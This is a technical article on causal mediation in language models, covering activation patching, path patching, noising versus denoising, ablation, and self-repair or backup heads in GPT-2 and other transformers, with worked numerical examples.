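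The engineer still has to choose how the other paths behave when defining one path's effect. In the numerical example with three paths, the longest path had an effect of 1 when the other paths stayed at their reference behaviour. If all the paths are active and we return only the arrow from Z to W to its reference value, W falls from 4 to 2 and Y falls from 8 to 4, so the path's effect is 4. The effect of 1 is what the path would add on its own, while the effect of 4 is what the outcome would lose if someone cut that path in the running system. Statisticians use both definitions. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* keeps the other paths at their reference behaviour, while *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* keeps them at the new treatment value.

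## What activation patching measures

Activation patching is the main way to measure these effects inside a language model. Researchers replace one of the model's internal values with the value it takes on another input, run the rest of the model, and record how the output changes. They use the result to decide which parts of the model produce a behaviour. The operation is a nested counterfactual, with the prompt as the cause, one part of the model as the mediator, and the model's output as the outcome.

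### A transformer as a causal graph

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer divides its prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each token into a long list of numbers. Those numbers begin the token's residual stream, a running total that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains that the stream at any point is the sum of the token's original numbers and the outputs of all earlier layers.

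Two kinds of component, attention heads and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, add to the stream. An attention head moves information between tokens. At each token it computes a query, compares the query with a key from each token so far, and copies information (the value) mostly from the tokens whose keys match best. The head "attends" to those tokens. An MLP layer is a small network that computes what to add at each token using only the stream at that token. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final token into logits, the scores for every possible next token. A higher logit means a higher probability.

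Each head, MLP layer and logit is a variable in a causal graph. Each component's input is a sum that includes the outputs of earlier components, so arrows run from each component to the later ones and directly to the logits. For a fixed prompt nothing is random, so the graph needs no background factors. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. A path from a head in the first layer to the logits can skip each of the 11 later layers or pass through any one of its 12 heads. That makes 13 to the power of 11, or about 1.8 trillion, paths, even without counting those through MLP layers.

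### One patch, two effects

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the basic procedure.

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save the output of one component, for example an MLP layer.
3. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite that component's output with the saved one.
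4. Let every later component compute as usual, and record the change in the logits for "Rome" and "Paris".
5. Repeat for each component of interest.

The choice of prompts determines which components the experiment can find. Patching from the Louvre prompt locates components that process the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation of the Colosseum prompt would locate components that process the prompt's language.

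The resulting number is a total effect of the component, because everything after the component can respond to the change. It is also an indirect effect of the prompt, because the change of landmark reaches the output only through that component, while all other routes start from the Colosseum prompt. Let X be the landmark, with the Colosseum as the reference value r and the Louvre as the new value x, and let Z be the MLP layer. The patched run gives the output Y(r, Z(x)). Subtracting Y(r) gives the natural indirect effect of the landmark through the layer.

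A large patching effect therefore doesn't show that the component affects the output directly, since its influence may pass through dozens of later heads. It also doesn't show that the component did most of the computation, because the saved value already contains the results of everything upstream. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron detects the combination and raises the logit for "Prize". If both words are replaced with random ones, restoring the neuron's original value is enough to bring "Prize" back, but restoring the head's output alone is not, even though the neuron needed the head to compute that value.

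Activation patching uses a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, an altered version on which it doesn't. Denoising patches a clean value into a corrupted run to test whether the behaviour returns, while noising patches a corrupted value into a clean run to test whether the behaviour breaks.

### From gender bias to facts

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied Pearl's definitions to gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to about 13.1. They measured effects as proportional changes in this ratio, so the total effect was 13.1 ÷ 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure the natural indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but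 set one neuron or attention head to the value it took when the prompt contained "man" or had been changed in an equivalent way.

When Vig and colleagues swapped "she" and "he" in sentences, patching 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads matched the effect of patching them all. The direct and indirect effects through heads also added up to roughly the total effect, so the mediated interaction was small. The effects of patching the model's neurons one at a time summed to 4.0, but patching them all together had an effect of 112.3. They concluded that neurons amplify one another, but some of the gap may come from measuring effects as ratios. If many neurons each slightly multiply the ratio of "he" to "she", individual effects that sum to 4.0 can produce a joint effect of up to about 54 on a single prompt, even if their effects on the logits are purely additive.

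Two years later, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used denoising to look for where a model recalls facts. Their method, causal tracing, has three runs. In the first, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The second adds random noise to the tokens for "Space Needle", which usually spoils the answer. The third keeps the noise but restores one internal state to its clean value. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring MLP layers recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention only 1.6.

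Meng and colleagues also measured a path-specific effect. They restored a clean state while holding the MLP layers at that token to their corrupted outputs, which blocked every path through those layers. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. The early states therefore acted through the MLP layers in between. This finding led the team to edit facts by changing the weights of a single MLP layer.

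### Separating a direct connection from a mediated one

Suppose that head A affects the output and a later head B reads from A. In one network, B copies A and the output is 2B. In another, B copies A and the output is A + B. Changing A from 0 to 1 raises the output by 2 in both networks, so an ordinary patch doesn't distinguish them. If we hold B at 0 while A changes, the output rises by 0 in the first network and by 1 in the second. Path patching uses this idea by letting the changed value reach only chosen downstream components.

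*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching to explain how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the indirect object, "Mary". They scored the model by the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 such sentences, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The corrupted sentences had the same grammar but three unrelated names, so no name occurred twice.

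Wang and colleagues measured the direct influence of one attention head on a receiver, which may be a later head or the logits.

1. Run the clean and corrupted prompts and save all internal values.
2. Run the clean prompt again with the sending head set to its corrupted output and every other head frozen at its clean output. Save the input that the receiver would get.
3. Run the clean prompt once more, changing only the receiver's input to the saved one. Let everything after the receiver compute as usual.

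When the receiver is the logits, the result is the natural direct effect of the sending head, with all other heads as mediators and the clean prompt as the reference. When the receiver is another head, the result is a path-specific effect, which passes through the chosen link between the two heads and then along every path from the receiver to the output. The second step recomputes the MLP layers, so a "direct" connection may still pass through them and is direct only relative to the other attention heads.

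Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. They label heads by layer and number, counting from zero. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 raised the logit difference directly by attending to "Mary" and copying it to the output, so they called these heads Name Movers. Heads 10.7 and 11.10, the Negative Name Movers, lowered it directly. Four S-Inhibition heads influenced the Name Movers' queries, reducing their attention to "John". The S-Inhibition heads depended on two groups of heads that detect the repeated name: Duplicate Token heads, and Induction heads working with Previous Token heads. The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, including a class of backup heads that take over when the Name Movers are removed.

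Ordinary patching also helped to show what the S-Inhibition heads pass on. Wang and colleagues patched in these heads' outputs from altered sentences, in which the position of the repeated name, its identity, or both indicated the wrong answer. When both were reversed, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". A weighted sum of the two signals predicted the results well, with weights of 2.31 for position and 0.99 for identity.

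Wang and colleagues also tested whether the circuit worked by itself. When they replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages over corrupted sentences, the circuit kept 87 per cent of the logit difference. It matched the whole model less well when they removed further heads from both. In a search for the worst case, they found sets of heads whose removal left the two as much as 3.09 logits apart. The explanation was therefore incomplete, although the circuit reproduced the model's normal behaviour well.

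In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023), Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues extended the method to any set of paths. They copied the shared parts of the graph until each path had its own copy of the input, then fed the corrupted prompt only to the paths that a hypothesis treats as unimportant. They showed that this computes Pearl's path-specific effect. They tested the method on induction, the ability to continue a phrase that occurred earlier in the text, in a small model with two attention layers. A standard account, in which one head marks each token with what came before it and another uses that mark to find the earlier phrase, explained only 28.2 per cent of the effect of the induction heads. Allowing information about the same tokens to pass through the other first-layer heads raised this to 48.6 per cent.

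### Noising and denoising measure different effects

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the two directions of activation patching measure different quantities. Denoising, which patches activations from the clean prompt into a run on the corrupted one, gives the natural indirect effect. Noising, which patches in the opposite direction, gives the total indirect effect, which is the natural indirect effect plus the mediated interaction. For several years, many researchers treated the score from either direction as the effect through a component. The paper reports that noising is the default method, so most published scores include the interaction.

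The model Y = 10 + 2X + 3Z + 4XZ from the first section shows the difference. Let X = 1 be the clean prompt, X = 0 the corrupted prompt, and Z the component. Denoising raises the average output from 10.6 to 12.1, and noising lowers it from 16.9 to 13.4.

| Experiment | Formula | Effect | Label in Vaidyanathan and colleagues | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising | Y(r, Z(x)) − Y(r) | natural indirect | pure indirect (PIE) | 1.5 |
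| Noising | Y(x) − Y(x, Z(r)) | total indirect | natural indirect (NIE) | 3.5 |
| Noising minus denoising | difference of the two rows above | mediated interaction | interaction (INT) | 2.0 |

Their warning that the "natural indirect effect" contains an interaction is thus about the total indirect effect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use the name differently. They take whichever prompt is running as the reference, so for them noising also gives a natural indirect effect, from the clean prompt to the corrupted one. Both usages are consistent, because which measure counts as "pure" depends on the baseline. With the clean prompt as the baseline, denoising includes the interaction, which is 2.0 with either baseline.

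A transformer produces interactions because of its skip connections, which carry information in the residual stream past each layer unchanged. A patched head adds its output to a stream that still contains everything that bypassed the head, including the outputs of the other heads in its layer. Later layers process the sum nonlinearly, so the effect of the patched output can depend on the rest of the stream.

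Heimersheim and Nanda had already described two simple cases. If a component C is active only when A and B both are, denoising A alone has no effect on C because B is still corrupted, while noising A alone switches C off, so the mediated interaction is positive. If C needs only one of A and B, denoising A alone switches C on, while noising A alone has no effect because B is still clean, so the mediated interaction is negative. An engineer who uses only denoising will miss both A and B in the first circuit, and one who uses only noising will miss both in the second.

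### How large the interaction can be

Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the size of the interaction depends on three things: how far the change of prompt moves the component's output, how far it moves everything that bypasses the component, and how curved the rest of the model is in between. Write δM and δB for the two movements. Then

|mediated interaction| ≤ |δM| × |δB| × (greatest curvature)

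The proof compares the effects that noising and denoising measure. Noising measures the effect of moving the component while the bypass has its clean value, and denoising measures the effect of the same movement while the bypass has its corrupted value. Only curvature can make these effects differ. Suppose the output is the square of M + B, and both M and B are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Noising M lowers the output by 3, from 4 to 1, and denoising M raises it by 1, from 0 to 1. The interaction is the difference between these effects, 2, which equals the second derivative of the square, 2, times δM and δB, each 1. If the later layers were linear between the two prompts, the interaction would be zero however far apart the activations were.

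The bound explains why Vig and colleagues found little interaction among heads, since swapping one pronoun changes the model's internal values only slightly. The bound also suggests that noising and denoising should agree best for similar prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this by ranking all of a model's attention heads with each method. A rank correlation of 1 means the orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 for a grammar task in which one word changes between singular and plural. For the indirect-object task, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when it used three new names. It was 0.603 for gender bias.

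Agreement can be far lower in larger models. The correlation fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium on the indirect-object task with new names. It fell to 0.10 in GPT-2 XL on Greater-Than, a task in which the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The corrupted Greater-Than prompt changes only the last two digits of the first year, replacing them with 01. The number of changed words therefore poorly predicts the size of the interaction, which depends on distances inside the model.

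Artificial test cases can hide the problem, so a method that handles them correctly may still go wrong on a trained model. Tracr compiles small programs into transformers, so that researchers know the right answer when they test a method for finding circuits. It stores each program variable in a separate part of the residual stream, so patching one variable rarely changes how the model uses another. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 compiled programs. The interaction was practically zero for every component and every pair of inputs in 99 of them. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where a patch changed the output.

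### Why removing the interaction doesn't fix the ranking

Denoising might be better than noising if the interaction distorts noising scores. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tried both methods on the indirect-object circuit, using 1,000 pairs of sentences and corrupted prompts with new names. The table gives the average effects on the logit difference for six heads.

| Head | Denoising | Noising | Mediated interaction |
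|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9, Name Mover | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 |
| 9.6, Name Mover | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
| 8.6, S-Inhibition | −0.021 | 1.214 | 1.236 |
| 5.5, Induction | 0.020 | 1.082 | 1.062 |
| 3.0, Duplicate Token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 |
| 10.7, Negative Name Mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | 0.365 |

Noising understates the Name Movers' role. Head 9.9 ranks first of 144 under denoising but twelfth under noising, because other heads also supply the right name in a clean run. Head 9.6 drops from second to 142nd. Its noising score is negative, meaning the model does slightly better when only this head takes its corrupted value, even though its job in the circuit is to copy the right name. The four backup heads that most resemble Name Movers fall from ranks between 4 and 12 to ranks between 15 and 128.

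Denoising underestimates the heads that supply information to later heads. Head 5.5 helps signal that "John" occurs twice. Restoring that signal in a sentence about three other people hardly changes the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", because the Name Movers still have no "Mary" to copy. All nine Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token heads rank among the top 26 under noising, but only head 5.5 does under denoising, in 19th place. A researcher who discarded the interaction would therefore miss most of the heads that detect repetition.

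Choosing a closer corrupted prompt does not solve this either. When the corrupted prompt only swaps the names, the interactions shrink and the two rankings nearly agree, but noising then leaves all four Induction heads out of the top 26. The averages also hide a lot of variation between sentence pairs. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the denoising effect varies by more than its average size.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose that researchers report the interaction as a finding in its own right. In this circuit, the interaction's sign tends to vary with a head's role. It is negative for Name Movers and positive for the heads that detect repetition, but it is also positive for the Negative Name Movers, whose role is entirely different. Wang and colleagues had already identified these roles, so the study doesn't establish that researchers could infer them from interactions in an unfamiliar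 circuit.

### Several components at once

Researchers who have scored components singly often go on to remove a whole group of them. Here a further kind of interaction arises, between the patched components themselves. For two components A and B,

effect of noising both = effect of noising A + effect of noising B + cross-interaction of A and B

The general theorem of Vaidyanathan and colleagues adds a cross-interaction term for every subset of two or more components in the group. Each single effect can also be split into its natural indirect effect and its mediated interaction. The 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit have about 67 million cross-interaction terms, and scores for single heads don't measure any of them.

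The interaction terms can be large enough to reverse a conclusion. Noising the 26 circuit heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while noising all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Noising only the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered it by 1.44, so those heads help when the circuit is intact. The cross-interaction between the two groups was −2.52, so once the circuit heads are noised, noising the other heads as well raises the logit difference by 1.08.

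On the Greater-Than task, the error was in the opposite direction. Removing one early MLP layer caused a loss of 0.374 logits and removing only the next caused a loss of 0.517, but removing both caused a loss of 1.107. The sum of the individual losses understated the joint loss by 0.216 because each layer partly compensates when the other is removed.

Cross-interactions also distinguish relationships between heads that single-head scores conflate. The cross-interaction was negative for all 36 pairs of an S-Inhibition head and a repetition-detecting head, as expected if the S-Inhibition heads need information from the repetition-detecting heads. It was positive for all eight pairs of an S-Inhibition head and a Negative Name Mover. For example, removing head 8.6 reduces the harm done by head 10.7 from 1.25 logits to 0.62.

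### Whether a measured effect carries over

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, ask whether a head that contributes 0.5 logits would still contribute 0.5 after a change to an earlier head. Researchers explaining circuits often assume it would, but single patches cannot in general confirm this because they test too few combinations of internal values.

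If a head A has a clean value of 0 and a later head B normally copies A, patching one head at a time cannot distinguish the hypothesis that the output is A + B from the hypothesis that it is A + B + A(B − A). When we patch A, B copies it, so B − A is 0 and the extra term vanishes. When we patch B alone, A stays at 0, so the term vanishes again. To distinguish the hypotheses, we have to set both heads in the same run. With A at 1 and B at 0, the output is 1 under the first hypothesis and 0 under the second.

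Kadu and colleagues prove how much single patches can miss in this way. If the connections between components are linear and an analyst considers every polynomial up to the third degree as a possible account of the output, single patches leave 30.0 per cent of the dimensions of that class undetermined for two components and 71.4 per cent for five. In 185 selected runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, every difference within the class tested was at least partly detectable with single patches. But in 171 of the runs, the kind of interaction shown in the example had a mean-square effect more than ten times as large when both components were patched together.

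They then measured the interaction directly between S-Inhibition heads and Name Movers. Write Y(u, v) for the output with the S-Inhibition head set to u and the Name Mover set to v, and write 0 for a clean value. The quantity

Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

is zero if the Name Mover's effect is the same whether or not the S-Inhibition head has changed. In the median run it was 2.62 per cent of the Name Mover's typical effect, averaged over the tested combinations as a root mean square. Single combinations were worse, with a median maximum of 17.4 per cent. A replication on 24 new prompts met both of the size limits that the team had registered in advance. Its planned comparison with heads outside the circuit was inconclusive, because most of the differences for those heads were too close to numerical noise.

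This near-additivity is consistent with the large interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found. S-Inhibition heads are thought to work by changing the Name Mover's output, but Kadu and colleagues forced that output to a chosen value, so their test excludes this influence. An ordinary patch of an S-Inhibition head includes it and measures a total effect, while holding the Name Mover's output fixed gives a controlled direct effect. The two heads' outputs can therefore have nearly additive effects on the logits even though one head strongly influences the other.

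For a given pair of prompts, activation patching still measures exactly how the output changes when one component changes, without the untestable assumptions that studies of people need. A clear effect shows that the component matters on those prompts. The absence of an effect is weaker evidence that it doesn't matter, but patching in the other direction as well takes only one more run per component and detects components in both the AND and the OR cases. Measuring a component's share of a behaviour, or the result of removing several components, also requires runs that patch several components together.

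Circuits found by patching can also support correct predictions about new inputs. Wang and colleagues reasoned that a model that finds the answer by detecting a repeated name should make more errors when both names are repeated. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and GPT-2 small then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

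Such a circuit may not be the only one that fits. Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, compared path patching with a faster method that discards attention heads based on their weights and their responses to clean and corrupted prompts. On a task that involved completing code documentation, the faster method found a circuit in GPT-2 small that outperformed the path-patching circuit, even though it lacked some of that circuit's heads.

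## A component's direct effect against the effect of removing it

Direct logit attribution and ablation are two common ways to measure a component's importance as a single number. Direct logit attribution measures the component's direct effect by calculating how much its own output adds to the logit of the answer. Ablation measures the total effect by replacing that output with zero, an average or a value from another input, and recording how far the logit falls. The two results would agree if nothing later in the network depended on the component. In language models they often differ greatly, because removing one component changes what later components do.

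### Reading a direct effect off the output

To turn the residual stream at the final token into logits, the model divides it by a measure of its overall size, S, and multiplies the result by a fixed matrix called the unembedding. The division is called normalisation. For one possible next token, the calculation is

```
logit = (c1 + c2 + ... + cn) · w / S
```

where c1 to cn are the token's original numbers and the component outputs that make up the stream, and w is the next token's column of the unembedding matrix, including some learned scaling. Suppose we replace one output, ci, with another value, ci′, and hold S and all the other outputs at their ordinary values. Every other term cancels, which leaves

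```
change in logit = (ci′ − ci) · w / S
```

If ci′ is zero, the change is −ci · w / S, which is the component's direct logit attribution with the sign reversed. Direct logit attribution therefore measures a natural direct effect, with the later components and the normalisation factor S as mediators. The derivation requires a fixed S because S depends on the whole stream, so if it could respond, changing one output would rescale the contributions of all the others.

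An ablation lets S and the later components respond. The total effect of the ablation minus its direct effect is the total indirect effect defined in the first section. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) uses this difference to measure self-repair, in which later changes offset part of the loss. For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

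Removing a component can also have a larger effect than its direct effect. A head at an earlier token has no direct effect on the final token's logits, because only a later attention head can move its information there. Removing the earlier head may still make the model's answer wrong.

### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared the two measures in a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each of the model's 32 attention layers and 32 MLP layers, they calculated its direct contribution to the logit of the most likely next token. They then ablated the layer by replacing its output with its output on each of 15 other prompts, one at a time.

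For most layers and prompts, a layer's direct contribution was larger than the effect of ablating the layer, and the two were poorly correlated except in late layers. Ablation had been expected to do at least as much damage as losing the direct contribution, since it might also break later layers that need the missing output.

To find out why, McGrath and colleagues recalculated every later layer's direct contribution after each ablation. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. They also found that, in the intact model, many late MLP layers lower the logit of the leading token, which they call erasure. These MLP layers lower it less when an attention layer that promotes the token is missing.

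The two responses were strongest at middle layers, where together they restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Compensation was most predictable at layer 23, where a linear fit to the removed attention layer's direct effect explained 92 per cent of the variance in compensation. That figure measures how regular the compensation was, not how much of the loss the model recovered. Almost all the compensation at layer 23 came from reduced erasure, whereas other attention layers contributed more when an earlier layer was removed.

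Wang and colleagues, who had found backup heads in GPT-2 small, suggested that the cause might be dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so would favour networks with backups. But Chinchilla shows the effect and was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for it. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself might occasionally break components and so favour networks that tolerate the damage.

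### Erasure and backup in a toy model

McGrath and colleagues use a small model to show how a total effect can be zero when the direct effect is not:

y = x + f(x, u)

Here u is the input, x is a component that normally equals u, and f is a later component. Suppose u is 1 and we remove x by setting it to 0. If f stays at its old value, y falls by 1, so the direct effect is −1. The total effect depends on how f responds. McGrath and colleagues give two rules for f that make the total effect zero. Under erasure, f = −x, and under self-repair, f is 0 when x has its normal value and f is u otherwise. The last row of the table adds a gradual form of self-repair, f = u − x.

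| Rule for f | f at x = 1, 0.5, 0 | y at x = 1, 0.5, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | −1, −0.5, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Self-repair by a switch | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1.5, 1 |
| Gradual self-repair | 0, 0.5, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Under erasure, f cancels x, so x contributes nothing to the final output even in the intact model. Under either kind of self-repair, the intact model's output comes from x, and f replaces it only when x is missing. The total effect of removing x isn't enough to distinguish these cases. We can separate erasure from self-repair by measuring f before and after the removal, but to distinguish a switch from a gradual response we also have to try an intermediate value of x.

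### Normalisation and erasing neurons

Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair in ordinary text rather than a set of factual prompts, and removed single heads rather than whole layers. They tested several model families, using a million tokens for most of the smaller models. For each head, they focused on the 2 per cent of tokens where its direct effect was largest. They found self-repair for many heads in later layers, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

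Some of the repair occurred even for heads in a last layer with nothing after them except normalisation. If removing a head's output shrinks the residual stream, the model divides everything that remains by a smaller number. Writing S′ for the new normalisation factor, Rushing and Nanda derive

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the right answer's logit is 15, the head's direct contribution is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2 per cent change in scale offsets more than half of the head's lost contribution, even though no other component's output has changed.

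When Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of one head in the small model Pythia-160M with its output on other text, the ratio was above 1 on 91 per cent of the selected tokens. When they replaced the output with zero, the ratio was above 1 on all of them. Across many layers and models, normalisation made up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this figure as rough because they had to cap extreme values to calculate it.

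They traced another part of the repair to individual neurons in the MLP layers. Suppose a head adds 1 to the answer's logit and a neuron that reads the head's output subtracts 0.7. Removing the head also removes the input that causes the neuron to subtract, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often accounted for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the single most important one made up for at least 10 per cent of a chosen head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of cases. The important neurons varied with the prompt.

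Rushing and Nanda also suggest why trained models might contain backups. Under their iterative inference hypothesis, many layers each refine the current guess at the next token, and a head that completes a task also writes a signal that the task is done. If that head is removed, the signal is missing and a later head does the task. As evidence, they report that GPT-2's backup heads also copy names in ordinary text, and that they copy names in the indirect-object task when given the residual stream from before the Name Mover heads. But heads that track the previous token or continue repeated phrases don't seem to have backups, so the hypothesis can't apply to every component.

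### Finding the backup heads

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) measured the backups in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit more directly. In the intact model, the right name's logit was 2.57 higher than the wrong name's. Removing all three Name Movers reduced this margin only to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the Name Movers while holding the backups at their ordinary outputs lowered the margin by a further 0.57, so the backups' response was one cause of the recovery.

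Removing one head at a time from the intact model is a poor way to find such backups. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant head to any method that examines the heads separately in the intact model. Their method, conditional co-ablation, has four steps:

1. Choose a group of primary components, here the Name Movers.
2. Measure the effect of removing each other head from the intact model.
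3. Remove the primary group and measure each head's effect again.
4. Rank the heads by how much their effects have grown.

Each ranking's score is the chance that it places a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing would score 0.5. The ranking from removing heads from the intact model scored 0.603, and the ranking from conditional co-ablation scored 0.941. The latter score fell to about 0.40 when the Name Movers in step 1 were replaced with other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage. Conditional co-ablation therefore finds heads that respond to the loss of the Name Movers in particular, rather than to any damage. It requires someone to identify the primary group first.

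### Repair as a standing counterweight

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent repair is usually a response that already operates in the intact model. They tested four models on whether statements were true or false, pairing each true statement with a false one that differed in a single detail. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53 to 57 per cent of the preference for the right verdict.

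Instead of removing the core, Ahmad and colleagues varied it by a dose, λ. At λ = 1 the core keeps its ordinary value, at λ = −1 it takes the value from the paired statement, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between them. At each dose, they measured how much another neuron, or a comparable part of a layer, supported the right verdict. They found that

support = own + γλ

where "own" and γ are constants for each part. If γ is negative, the part supports the verdict more as the core weakens, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. If γ is positive, it is a relay, which passes on the core's signal. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B opposed the right verdict by 2.1 logits when the core was intact, but supported it by 1.1 when the core was fully reversed.

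Of the 81 parts tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two doses in between fairly well. But the intermediate doses test only whether the response is smooth, and other gentle curves might also fit. The response levelled off beyond full reversal. The size of γ tended to be larger when the part's input weights aligned closely with the core's output, which suggests the response depends on fixed connections. The main experiments covered only one kind of task.

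An ordinary ablation applies a single dose on this scale, and the experimenter doesn't choose its size. In a further test on the indirect-object task, replacing the Name Mover head 9.6 with its average output gave a dose outside the range from −1 to 1 for 40 per cent of prompt pairs, compared with 8 per cent for head 9.9. A regular response can therefore look erratic when researchers measure it by ablation.

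### Where the explanations conflict

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation, while Ahmad and colleagues say it has one. Ahmad and colleagues' evidence on the indirect-object circuit supports a gradual response more clearly than it supports their description of repair as the release of opposition. When they varied heads 9.6 and 9.9, seven of the ten later heads they tested followed the straight-line rule, all with negative slopes. They label five of the seven as backups. Head 10.7, a Negative Name Mover that lowers the right name's logit in the intact model, had by far the steepest slope.

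"Release of opposition" describes head 10.7 well, but a negative slope doesn't by itself show that a head opposes the answer. In the toy model, erasure and gradual self-repair both have a slope of −1, although only erasure subtracts from the output when x is intact. The eight backup heads that Gong and colleagues studied already added 0.57 to the preference for the right name before any ablation, so they were neither opposing the answer nor dormant. Their contribution grew as the researchers removed more Name Movers. The results of both studies fit a gradual backup better than a switch.

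The findings on normalisation conflict less than they seem to. Ahmad and colleagues calculate that normalisation could explain at most 4.5 per cent of the change in the neurons they checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's figure of around 30 per cent. But Ahmad's team replaced the core's value with one from the opposite statement, which need not shrink the residual stream, and they accept that normalisation matters when researchers delete a component. When Gong and colleagues deleted heads and held normalisation fixed, the backups kept about 80 per cent of their growth and the method's score rose from 0.941 to 0.983. Normalisation therefore adds to self-repair after a deletion but doesn't create the backups in this circuit.

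### Holding later components fixed

Since later components can hide the effect of removing an earlier one, one remedy is to stop them from responding. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) do this with witnesses, which are later components that they pin to their ordinary values during an ablation. The idea comes from philosophical work on causation. In one example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy had not thrown, so comparing the outcomes with and without her throw shows no effect. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock never hits the bottle, the bottle survives without Suzy's throw, and the comparison shows that her throw had an effect.

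To score a group of heads, they patch corrupted values into the group on a clean prompt and pin some of the later heads to their clean values. They seldom know in advance which heads to pin, so they average over many choices. On the indirect-object task, this reverses the ranking:

| Group | Effect with later heads free | Effect with witnesses pinned |
|---|---|---|
| Name Movers | 0.14 | 1.16 |
| Backup heads | 0.74 | 0.60 |

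The Name Movers score low at first because the backups compensate for their removal. Removing the backups doesn't produce the same compensation because most backups are in later layers than the two strongest Name Movers, and a head can't respond to a change in a later layer.

The figures in the table appear to be for whole groups of heads patched together, so the score of 0.74 doesn't necessarily contradict *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, which reports that single backup heads score low. When we remove one backup, the Name Movers and the other backups still supply the name, but when we remove all the backups at once, they can no longer compensate for one another. The group can therefore matter a great deal even if each member scores close to zero.

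Pinning also changes which effect the experiment measures. Pinning every later head measures the component's direct effect relative to the other heads, as path patching to the logits does, while pinning only some of them measures a path-specific effect. Pinning them all would therefore give a very low score to a head that matters only because later heads use its output, such as a head that detects a repeated name.

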